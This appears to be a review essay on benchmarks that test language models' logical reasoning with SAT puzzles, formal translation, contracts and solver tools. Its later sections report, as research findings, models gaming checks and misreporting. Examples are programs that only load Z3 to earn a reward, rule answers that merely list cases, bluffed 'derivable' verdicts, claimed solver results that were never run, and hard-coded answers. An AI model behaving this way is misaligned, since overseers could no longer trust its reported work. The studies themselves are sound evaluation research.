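*SATBench* contains 2,100 story puzzles, each built from a SAT formula with 4 to 50 clauses. GPT-4o invents a setting and gives each variable a meaning. In one example, three musicians choose whether to perform in jazz, rock, both or neither, and x(2,1) means "Carol performs in rock". GPT-4o then turns each clause into a condition, so that ¬x(2,1) ∨ x(1,0) becomes "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." The tested model must decide whether all the conditions can be true at once and explain its answer.

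The researchers ran two checks on the puzzles and dropped any that failed either one. First, GPT-4o compared the conditions with the original clauses. Second, a language model translated the conditions back into a formula, and a SAT solver determined whether it had the same status (satisfiable or unsatisfiable) as the original. The second check can miss errors, because two formulas can both be satisfiable and still mean different things. Testing for equivalence, as LogicSkills does, would be stricter.

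People then reviewed 100 puzzles. They found that the setting matched the formula every time and that the conditions matched the clauses 97% of the time. One faulty condition came from the clause ¬x(2,0) ∨ x(2,1), which rules out the case where Dr. Brown has project 0 but not project 1. GPT-4o wrote that if Dr. Brown does not have project 0, then Dr. Brown has project 1. This instead rules out the case where Dr. Brown has neither project.

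The wording about Carol and Bob carries another risk because the clause allows both parts to be true, but many readers take "either … or" to exclude that. FOLIO adopts the exclusive reading as a rule. A model that reads the conditions this way may correctly find a puzzle unsatisfiable when the answer key marks it satisfiable.

The prompt also states that the setting adds no constraints and that all the choices are independent, so the model must not assume, for example, that a musician can't play two sets at once. This keeps the answer key correct, but it removes much of what makes ordinary text hard.

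The researchers tested 22 models. These are the results for five, where "hard" means more than 30 clauses:

| Model | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 58.2% |

Averaged over all 22 models, accuracy on hard puzzles was 67.3% for satisfiable ones and 39.3% for unsatisfiable ones. The researchers describe o4-mini's 65.0% as close to the 50% expected from guessing, but its accuracies on the two types add up to 156%, whereas guessing would give an expected total of 100% however often the guess was "satisfiable". GPT-4o's add up to 100%, so its answers on hard puzzles were no better than guessing. Much of the lower accuracy on unsatisfiable puzzles comes from the familiar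 bias towards answering "satisfiable", though DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite bias.

GPT-4o also judged the explanations behind correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles, but gave both the right verdict and a sound explanation on only 46.1%. On unsatisfiable puzzles, the figures were 66.4% and 61.1%. The researchers conclude that models often answer "satisfiable" without having found an assignment that works.

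This is probably true, but the marking exaggerates the contrast. For a satisfiable puzzle, GPT-4o had to extract a complete assignment from the explanation, treating any variable the explanation didn't mention as false, and a single failed clause made the explanation invalid. For an unsatisfiable puzzle, it only had to decide whether the explanation reflected the real contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's judgements 93% of the time, and its main error was to reject a sound explanation because it had extracted an incomplete assignment. If the tested model were asked to list a value for every variable, a program could mark the satisfiable puzzles.

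### How faulty stories affect a ranking

Suppose that a share e of the stories have a different answer from the formulas behind them, and that a model answers a share a of the stories correctly as written. If its mistakes are unrelated to the faulty stories, its published score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1)

With e = 3%, models with true accuracies of 98% and 95% would score about 95.1% and 92.3%. Both lose almost three points, but the gap between them hardly changes.

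The faulty stories can distort the comparison if the models treat them differently. One model might follow the literal wording of a clumsy condition while another follows the likely intended meaning. The gap between their scores can then shift by up to three points in either direction, which is more than o4-mini's 1.9-point lead over DeepSeek-R1.

This matters more now that models make so few mistakes. *HyperLogic* reports scores for three 2026 models on 200 of these puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro made four mistakes (98.0%), GPT-5.6 Sol made five (97.5%) and GLM-5.3 made six (97.0%). If 3% of the stories have a faulty condition, a set of 200 would contain about six. Some faulty conditions don't change the answer, so wrong answers in the key probably don't explain every mistake. But three errors in a sample of 100 puzzles are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so nobody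 can tell how many of the mistakes are the models' own. A person could find out in an afternoon by reading the few puzzles that strong models fail.

### Problems written before their formulas

*LLMEval-Logic* (May 2026) takes the other approach. It is a Chinese benchmark whose annotators started from everyday situations, such as scheduling between roommates or borrowing from a library, and wrote the premises and question in ordinary language. Experts then audited the formal version of each problem, and Z3 verified the answer. The Base set has 246 single-question problems, along with about 1,400 expert-written yes-or-no statements about what a faithful formalisation must contain.

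For the Hard set, AI agents took Base problems that models usually answered correctly and rewrote them to be harder. LLMEval, the team behind the benchmark, lists six strategies. The agents could add branches, misleading facts or explicit uncertainty, ask for a set of answers, change a fact hypothetically, or refer to the same thing by different names. Other agents had to approve each rewrite. The result was 190 problems with 938 sub-questions. These are some of the scores:

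| Model | Base | Hard, whole problems | Hard, sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 37.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 36.7% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 69.0% | 36.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 71.8% | 32.6% | 68.4% |

The best score fell from 74.0% to 37.5% on whole Hard problems, but the scoring rule also changed. A Hard problem counts only if the model gets all of its roughly five sub-questions right. A model that answered 76% of sub-questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would get about 25% of whole problems right. Per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no worse on the Hard set than on the Base set. The two kinds of question differ, so this doesn't show that the rewriting failed, but the 37.5% doesn't measure how much harder the rewriting made the reasoning.

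Turning thinking off made almost no difference to Claude's scores, which would be surprising if the problems mainly required long deductions. Some of the errors may come from how the model reads the text, or from answers in the key that a reader could dispute.

In the benchmark, models also had to formalise the problems themselves. Even when given the symbols, the best model scored only 60.16% when its formalisation had to pass checks against both Z3 and the experts' statements.

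### What a solver can't confirm

A solver receives only the formulas, so it can confirm that an answer follows from them but not that they match the text. MALLS, a dataset of about 28,000 sentences that GPT-4 paired with formulas, contains the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its formula reverses the implication, so it means that every relaxing vacation includes both. Given a relaxing vacation, a solver will correctly derive from the formula that it had beautiful scenery, which doesn't follow from the sentence. Brunello and colleagues, who audited FOLIO, also checked 100 sentences from MALLS. They found 42 wrong formulas and judged 51 of the sentences ambiguous.

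Using two independent translators helps, but they can misread a text in the same way. *HyperLogic*, another Chinese benchmark that starts from the text, uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as its translators. A human expert, helped by an AI agent, reviews both formalisations and the answers that solvers derive from them. Of the audited questions on which the two answers agreed, both formalisations needed correction in 27.0%, and the text was ambiguous in another 14.3%.

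The team's method for finding such errors compares two sets of worlds: M, those the formalisation allows, and N, those the text allows.

- A world in M but not in N reveals a missing rule. The checker takes worlds that the formalisation allows and looks for a sentence in the text that forbids them.
- A world in N but not in M reveals an invented rule. The checker deletes one constraint at a time and looks at the worlds this lets in. If the text permits one of them, the constraint was too strict.

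For example, someone formalising the musicians' story might assume that nobody performs in both genres. Deleting that constraint allows a world where Alice performs in both jazz and rock. Nothing in the story rules this out, so the constraint should be left out. The method gives the reader a concrete case, which is easier to judge than a page of formulas, but someone still has to read the text correctly.

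Models make the same kind of error when they write programs for solvers. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 combinatorial problems in English and had them describe each one in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. A solver then searched for solutions, and between 88.8% and 92.5% of those it returned passed an independent check, depending on the model. Most of the others presumably solved a different problem from the one in the text.

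### The same problem in different words

Two studies from 2025 measured what happens when researchers reword a problem and leave its logic alone. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, used ten standard constraint problems and Sudoku. They first gave each problem a new setting. Sudoku, for instance, became a puzzle about placing queens in different garments on a chessboard. They then added a distracting sentence as well. Three models each had one attempt at describing each version in MiniZinc:

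| Version | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 | 30 of 33 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 | 22 of 33 |
| New setting and distraction | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 of 33 |

All three models could describe a well-known problem about scheduling cars on a production line, but failed when it was rewritten as a problem about assembling knapsacks. They treated the demand for each type of knapsack as a single total. The models did much better on problems that kept an explicit mathematical statement, even with the distraction.

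The last row probably overstates the damage. Several of the distractions introduced a goal, such as minimising the unused area of a park "by covering the whole park". The models then wrote optimisation problems, which Pellegrino and Mauro, marking by hand, counted as incorrect because the original asked only for a valid layout. But if a valid layout exists, the one with the least unused area is also valid. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that some of their rewrites may not be equivalent to the originals. Running both versions through a solver and comparing the solutions would have separated harmless changes from real errors.

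Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, tested translation into logic. They took five existing datasets and varied how each text referred to the same thing, so that a "student" in one sentence might be "the pupil" in the next. A model translated the text and a solver derived the answer. Averaged over their six combinations of dataset and solver, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 57.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 86.3% to 48.8%. (The paper's text gives an overall fall from 0.51 to 0.24, which doesn't fit the scores in its own results table.)

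The main cause was what the researchers call symbol drift. A model that writes Student(x) in one formula and Pupil(x) in another has given the solver two unrelated predicates, so the solver can't derive that Ann is tired from "all students are tired" and "Ann is a pupil". Telling the models to use consistent symbols didn't help much, but having them keep a table of which expressions share a symbol raised GPT-4's score on the reworded texts to 80.9%.

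This explains why the nonsense words in LogicSkills did so little harm. LogicSkills replaced every occurrence of an ordinary word with the same nonsense word, so the model never had to match two expressions with the same meaning. The same point limits what the result shows about reasoning, since a model that answered in prose would not need to choose symbols and might be unaffected by the change from "student" to "pupil". All the models in both studies are now old, so current systems may not show drops of the same size.

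Supplying the symbols removes the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) separate choosing the symbols from translating a sentence once the symbols are fixed. They tested only the second step and found that models such as o3-mini were good at it. In the FOLIO audit, Brunello and colleagues found that o3-mini translated about 80% of individual sentences correctly. Only about 82% of the reference formulas in the part of FOLIO they audited were right, so even a perfect translator could not have scored much higher.

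The same study shows how a poor scoring method can hide translation errors. The MALLS scoring method ignores quantifiers and compares formulas by filling in a truth table for their predicates. It therefore treats a formula about every country as identical to the same formula about some country. It also gives one correct translation of "Every country located in EU is an EU country" a score of only 7/8, because the translation uses one predicate where the reference formula uses two.

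### Contracts and unstated assumptions

In these rewording studies, the text still contains everything the solver needs, but contracts often leave some of it out. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The task is to decide whether a clause entails a given statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflected how people interpret contracts. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples using the strict test of entailment that a solver applies, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to "neutral".

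They then compared five models' own verdicts with the results from Z3, which worked from the models' translations of the same clauses. These are the two most common kinds of disagreement with the strict labels, as shares of all examples:

| Model | "Neutral" marked as entailed: model | Z3 | Entailed marked as "neutral": model | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
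| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The models tended to find an entailment where the strict label was "neutral", while Z3 tended to return "neutral" where the strict label was an entailment. So even by the strict standard, many of Z3's "neutral" results were wrong. These errors came from the translation rather than the solver, because the translation had left out something the clause stated or had used different symbols for the same thing.

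Z3's results were less accurate than the model's direct verdict for four of the five models. Part of this gap comes from code that never ran properly, which counted as wrong and affected 23.6% of DeepSeek's examples. Claude was more accurate with Z3 (74.5%) than without it (63.1%), but the 74.5% figure conflicts with its listed errors with Z3, which add up to only 12% of the examples and would put its accuracy at about 88%.

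The researchers also asked each model to reason over its own formal translation and report the result as if it had run the solver. The models often reported an entailment or a contradiction when Z3 returned "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% if we leave out invalid code. A formal-looking answer is therefore not evidence that the model followed the formulas.

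When the translation is accurate and Z3 still returns "neutral", whether Z3 or the model is right depends on what the clause leaves unstated. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement being tested is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Z3's answer is more defensible here, because the parties might have disclosed the information for a purpose that the agreement never mentions. A lawyer would want to know about that gap before relying on the statement.

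Another clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The strict label for the statement "confidential information may include information conveyed verbally" is "neutral", because the clause doesn't state that speech is a way of disclosing information. But anyone who understands "disclose" knows that it is. The missing premise is part of the words' meaning, not a fact of the case, so a model that answers "entailment" has read the clause correctly.

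People also find it hard to tell "entailed" from "neutral". The two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between these two labels. A difference of a few points between two models on this test therefore means little. Wang and colleagues suggest having a solver find the smallest set of added assumptions that would change a "neutral" result, and letting a lawyer decide whether to accept them. A benchmark could similarly publish the background assumptions it allows, or score each answer under both the strict and the ordinary reading.

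### How well formal scores predict reasoning in prose

The three models that scored within a point of each other on the SAT stories were far apart on the *HyperLogic* Base set, at 77.6%, 51.8% and 45.6%. Human-written text alone doesn't explain this gap. *HyperLogic* also tested the models on the original problems, which students wrote in ordinary Chinese before AI agents made them harder, and there they scored 89.8%, 83.9% and 87.3%. The gap widened when the problems grew to about 3,300 characters of background and nearly five sub-questions, all of which had to be answered correctly. GLM-5.3, which scored lowest on the Base set, ran out of space without giving a readable answer in 17% of its attempts.

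The types of error support the same conclusion. An AI model sorted the mistakes of all seven models in the study, so the shares are approximate. Missing valid cases or including invalid ones accounted for 50% to 64% of each model's mistakes, and misreading a rule or a fact accounted for 12% to 26%. Both were rarer in better models, but misreading fell by a smaller proportion. GPT-5.6 Sol misread something in roughly 1.5% of sub-questions, compared with 3.8% for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, the model with the lowest score on whole problems. Sol made other errors in about 6% of sub-questions, compared with 23% for Doubao. Misreading therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve at deduction.

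Formal scores should therefore be a fair guide to large differences between models on texts that state all their rules, because formal problems and such texts both mainly require keeping track of cases. They are a poor guide to small differences among strong models, and a worse one to tasks like reading contracts, where the hard part is deciding which unstated premises to allow. If a model does badly on formulas because of the notation, it may do better in prose than its score suggests.

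Few studies directly measure how a model's performance on formal problems relates to its performance on the same problems in ordinary language. Wang, Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found combinatorial problems harder in natural language than in an equivalent formal encoding. *SATBench* would allow the same comparison for satisfiability, since every story is based on a formula. A researcher could remove the faulty stories, pad the formulas to about the length of the stories, and give a model both versions. The researcher could then count how many of the problems the model solved as formulas it also solved as stories.

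## Keeping the test informative when models train on it or use solvers

A model can get a high score because it was trained on thousands of problems from the same generator or because it used a solver. In either case, the score may be weak evidence of how well the model reasons on other problems or without a solver.

### New problems from a known generator

BeyondBench, the generator by Srivastava and colleagues, can make more than 10^15 versions of each of its 44 tasks. Even if a training corpus held 10^12 versions of a task, the chance that it contained a given new problem would be at most one in a thousand, so a model can't do well by remembering answers.

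But this calculation counts every version as a different problem, and many differ only in surface form. In the Tower of Hanoi, the generator labels the three pegs with different letters, which alone turns one puzzle into 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 versions. A model that has learned the method from one version can use it on the rest. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, since they claim protection only against memorising exact problems and count learned strategies as genuine algorithmic learning.

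BeyondBench also reports that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K's school word problems get only about 50% on its own hard tasks, such as Sudoku, and concludes that fixed benchmarks overstate reasoning. These tasks have little in common with school word problems, so new word problems of the same kind would be a fairer test of whether models had memorised the old ones.

### A checker as a training reward

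A program that checks a model's answers on a test can also check them during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions, and a generator can keep producing new problems.

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, applied this method to SATBench, the story puzzles built from SAT formulas. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It first imitated solutions to 1,260 synthetic problems, each with a program that called a solver. It then practised on 1,575 SATBench puzzles with solvers available, and Sun and Meel tested it on the other 525. The reward had four parts:

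- 0.1 for giving the final answer in the right format
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 − ε for a wrong answer, where ε is a small extra penalty
- 0.1 if the last program ran without errors and used the solver assigned for that puzzle
- 1 if Z3 found the model's formula equivalent to the one behind the story

The penalty discourages guessing. If a model is right with probability p, answering scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" only when p is above (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is slightly more than half.

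They also trained a version, called ReTool, that could write and run programs but got no reward for using a solver or writing a faithful formula. Outside SATBench, they tested on the 2025 AIME and Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of puzzle.

| Model | SATBench | Enigmata | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1% | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReTool | 83.5% | 47.9% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% | 88.3% |
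| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% | – |

The rise from 14.1% to 97.2% overstates how much the model learned about logic. SATBench's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The untrained model scored far lower because fewer than 20% of its answers were in a format the marker could read. The 13.7-point lead over ReTool is a better measure of what the solver training added.

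After SAT-RL training on SATBench-style puzzles, the 9B model scored about four points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on SATBench but nearly 13 points lower on Enigmata. Using SATBench to rank the two models on general reasoning would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

The training transferred to other puzzles. The Enigmata score rose by 26 points, 12 more than with ReTool, and accuracy on code-breaking puzzles went from 15% to 100%. Some of these gains may again come from better formatting. On the AIME, the trained model gave only four more correct answers out of 240. This is weak evidence about transfer to mathematics, because the untrained model already solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once.

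A designer who expects models to train on a benchmark can keep a few families of problems out of the public generator and report scores on them separately. If a model scored much higher on the public families, the gap would show how much of its score came from training on them.

### Passing the check without finding the rule

Training rewards whatever the checker accepts. When Sun and Meel removed the reward for an equivalent formula, some of the model's programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message that it had loaded. This still earned the 0.1 reward for a working program. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of programs with a faithful formula fell further, from 94.0% to 80.6%.

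Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in tasks where a model has to infer a rule. The model reads descriptions of trains, some of them eastbound, and has to say what the eastbound ones have in common. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can also just list each eastbound train ("train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound"), and a checker that only compares labels will accept the list.

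To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but keep their properties the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

GPT-5-mini gave no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Of the 498 shortcuts from all models, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Some were lists in the form of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or … or car10_1". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the models had to give a rule, and this is the easiest way to write a list as one.

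GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not trained with verifiable rewards, produced no shortcuts. These models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renamed check. A gap between the two scores appeared midway through training with the ordinary checker and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the renamed check. This is good evidence that the choice of checker can lead a model to list instead of generalise, at least on this benchmark.

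Renaming the objects in a problem detects a formula that merely lists them only if it lists them by name. GPT-5.2's 370-node formula for an INDUCTION problem listed objects by their properties, so it would pass any renaming test. Testing on held-out worlds can expose both kinds of list, but it can also mark a sensible rule wrong because the designer chose a different one. Renaming avoids this problem because a rule about properties gives the same labels before and after.

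### Paying for a bare verdict

A reward can also teach a model to favour one verdict. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave small models facts and rules and asked whether a goal could be derived from them. To show that it couldn't, the model had to list everything that could be derived, and a program checked the list. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for the answer "derivable", even without a valid proof, and a reward of r for "underivable" with a valid list.

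Suppose the goal is underivable and the model's lists are valid with probability p. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, while the bluff "derivable" always earns b. Honesty pays better when

pr/b > 1

One model started with p = 0.77, so with b = 1 the reward for a valid list had to be above about 1.30. No training run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on most underivable problems. Most runs well below it ended that way. A few runs just below it recovered because the model's lists improved quickly enough.

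Raising r much further caused the opposite error. In a bug-finding version with pr/b at 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When the researchers rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list, the model gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of underivable problems throughout training.

After one of the models had learned to bluff, a simple classifier could still predict from its activations which goals were derivable, so the wrong verdicts didn't mean that the model had lost this information. Rewards like this could contribute to the bias towards "satisfiable" on SAT problems, though the experiment doesn't test that.

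### Solving a problem, programming it and using a solver

A benchmark needs separate scores for solving a problem unaided, writing a program that solves it, and working with a solver over several turns while correcting mistakes. The BeyondBench leaderboard includes results with tools for the GPT-5 family. GPT-5 leads o3 overall, by 83.6% to 80.4%, but it loses 16.8 points without tools, which would put it well behind o3.

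*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided solving on 200 business problems, such as scheduling shifts or choosing which warehouses to open. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints 65.0% of the time and also came within 0.1% of the best possible value on 30.5% of the problems. On warehouse location, the six models met the constraints 85% of the time on average but never found a best solution. The problems may be hard to optimise, but this would also happen if the written goal didn't match the solver's goal, so the problems need checking by hand.

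Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compared unaided solving with writing a program. Six models worked on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic-grid puzzles, with 100 examples of each. They either gave the answer directly or wrote a program in Python or for Z3, with up to five revisions if the program crashed or found no solution. Writing a program did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task. (The paper's breakdown by type of model adds up to 16.)

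The margin is small, since programs would do worse in at least 15 of the combinations about 15% of the time if each were a coin flip. The result is still surprising, because the computer does the search when the model writes a program. The most common fault was a misstated constraint, such as a meeting window that closed at 16:00 instead of 18:00. If the program still ran and returned a plan, revision couldn't fix the error because there was no sign that the plan was wrong. Some programs contained no search. The model had worked out an answer in its reasoning and written it into the code, so running the program didn't check the answer.

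Later models did much better when they could write, run and revise programs freely. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, gave twelve models 329 combinatorial problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard or colouring a network. With tools, a model could run Python code, including Z3 and SAT solvers, for up to eight rounds. These are the results for six models:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
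|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |

Tools changed the ranking as well as the scores. Grok 4.20 ranked second of the twelve models without tools and fifth with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, probably because it ran without extended thinking and its programs did the search it would otherwise have skipped. The two Claude models mostly wrote loops that tried every possibility, while Grok used Z3 in 44% of its calls. So the score with tools measures general programming as much as skill with a solver.

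These results don't contradict Amonkar and colleagues' findings. In their study, models had to write a program and could revise it only after it failed, whereas models in MathConstraint could look at a working program's output and try something else. The two studies also used different problems and models.

Accuracy also depends on how many rounds the models are allowed. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off at four rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. The loss might have been smaller if the models had known the limit and could have planned for it.

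A program that checks the rules can also help a model without solving anything for it. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) let models make moves on logic puzzles and see which rule each mistake broke. Of 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20.2% in a single response and 56.0% with this feedback.

### Training a model to use Z3

*Sequent-Prover* describes models trained to work with the Z3 solver over several turns. A larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first attempted about 3,000 questions from FOLIO, ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT (logic games from a law school entrance exam), plus a few from other sources. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer with meaningful solver code. They trained smaller models to imitate those attempts, then to prefer them to failed or poorly supported ones.

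They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. Training raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right all four times from 64.1% to 91.7%. Before training, it already got 97.0% of the problems right at least once in four attempts, so most of the gain was in consistency.

Only 14.5% of the problems were in the "hard reasoning" category, and many tested reading or general knowledge. The gains were larger on logic problems. On RuleTaker, which was not a training source, the share of problems answered correctly all four times rose from 39.5% to 98.5%. The largest model, a 27-billion-parameter one, started at 99.1% accuracy, so it had almost no room to improve.

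A model can answer correctly without using the solver properly, by reasoning in prose and adding some irrelevant code. *Sequent-Prover* tests for this by checking whether the code is trivial and computing a grounding score. Code is trivial if, for example, it is empty or contains only statements such as "true" or "5 = 5". The grounding score is the share of the problem's words, excluding common ones, that appear anywhere in the code. An answer counts as "verified-correct" only if it is right and the attempt includes a result from Z3 and non-trivial code with a grounding score of at least 25%.

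These measures catch code unrelated to the problem, but not code that misstates it. For the premise "all raths are uffish", a program that states "everything uffish is a rath" gets the same grounding score as a correct one. A correct program that calls its predicates P and Q scores close to zero. The researchers also used these measures to select the training examples, so some of the improvement in grounding may be stylistic. SATBench allows a stricter test because each story comes with a formula, so Sun and Meel could compare the model's formula with the original.

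### Making harder problems as models improve

When models solve nearly everything, a benchmark can no longer rank them. MathConstraint handles this by rerunning its generator with larger or more demanding settings. Pati and colleagues have released two sets so far. Without tools, ten frontier and near-frontier models averaged 80.5% on the easier set and 42.0% on the harder one.

The generator covers 39 types of problem, and a solver determines whether each problem has a solution. MathConstraint checks a model's solution by adding it to the constraints and running the solver again, which works even when there are too many solutions to list. BeyondBench instead lists all the solutions in advance.

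If the model answers that there is no solution, the checker only checks whether that verdict is correct. Since 30.7% of the harder problems have no solution, a model could get that score by always giving this answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower without tools because it nearly always claimed that a solution existed and then gave an invalid one. Its yes-or-no verdicts were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for always answering "yes".

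The generator also keeps a problem only if at least one frontier model fails it. This makes the set harder for the models that did the filtering than for others. Suppose six models each solve 90% of the candidate problems and their mistakes are unrelated. All six solve 0.9^6 = 53% of the problems, and the filter removes these. Each model then solves

(0.90 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) ≈ 79%

of what remains. A seventh model of the same ability, with unrelated mistakes, would still solve 90% and would look much better than the other six. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller. A designer can avoid it by filtering with one group of models and ranking another, or by choosing the generator's settings in advance and keeping every problem.

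### How old the scores are

A weak score may describe a model that its developer has since replaced. These are the best results from the 2026 studies in this section, leaving out the models that the researchers trained themselves:

| Test | Some of the newest models tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ConstraintBench | GPT-5.2-pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% with the best possible value |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.3% in one response, 56.0% with feedback |
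| MathConstraint, harder set | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.9% without tools, 80.9% with them |
| Enigmata | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% |
| SATBench | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% |

All of these scores predate the models released in autumn 2026, so they can't show what is hard for the best current systems. SATBench is already close to saturated, since some of its stories don't match their formulas.

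The settings can affect a score as much as the model does. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single response with reasoning turned off and 27.0% at the highest reasoning effort. A published score should come with the date, the reasoning effort, the tools and the limit on rounds.

### Weak puzzle scores and new theorems

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Only months earlier, the best models had failed nearly half of a set of pencil puzzles, even with feedback on every move.

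The puzzle scores come from older models, so part of the contrast may reflect progress since then. The two kinds of result also measure different things. A benchmark score is an average over many problems, usually with one attempt at each, while a theorem needs only one successful proof. A laboratory with a reliable checker can discard any number of failed attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof.

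*Sequent-Prover* shows how far apart these measures can be. On 180 problems, the untrained 4B model was right 65.7% of the time on a single attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, it was right at least once on 91.1% of them and every time on only 13.9%.

The tasks also require different methods. A new proof may depend on an idea that makes a long search unnecessary, whereas a pencil puzzle may require dozens of moves with no mistakes. A low puzzle score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do original mathematics. A proof of VP ≠ VNP also doesn't show that the system behind it would reliably finish a large Sudoku unaided, which would have to be tested directly.
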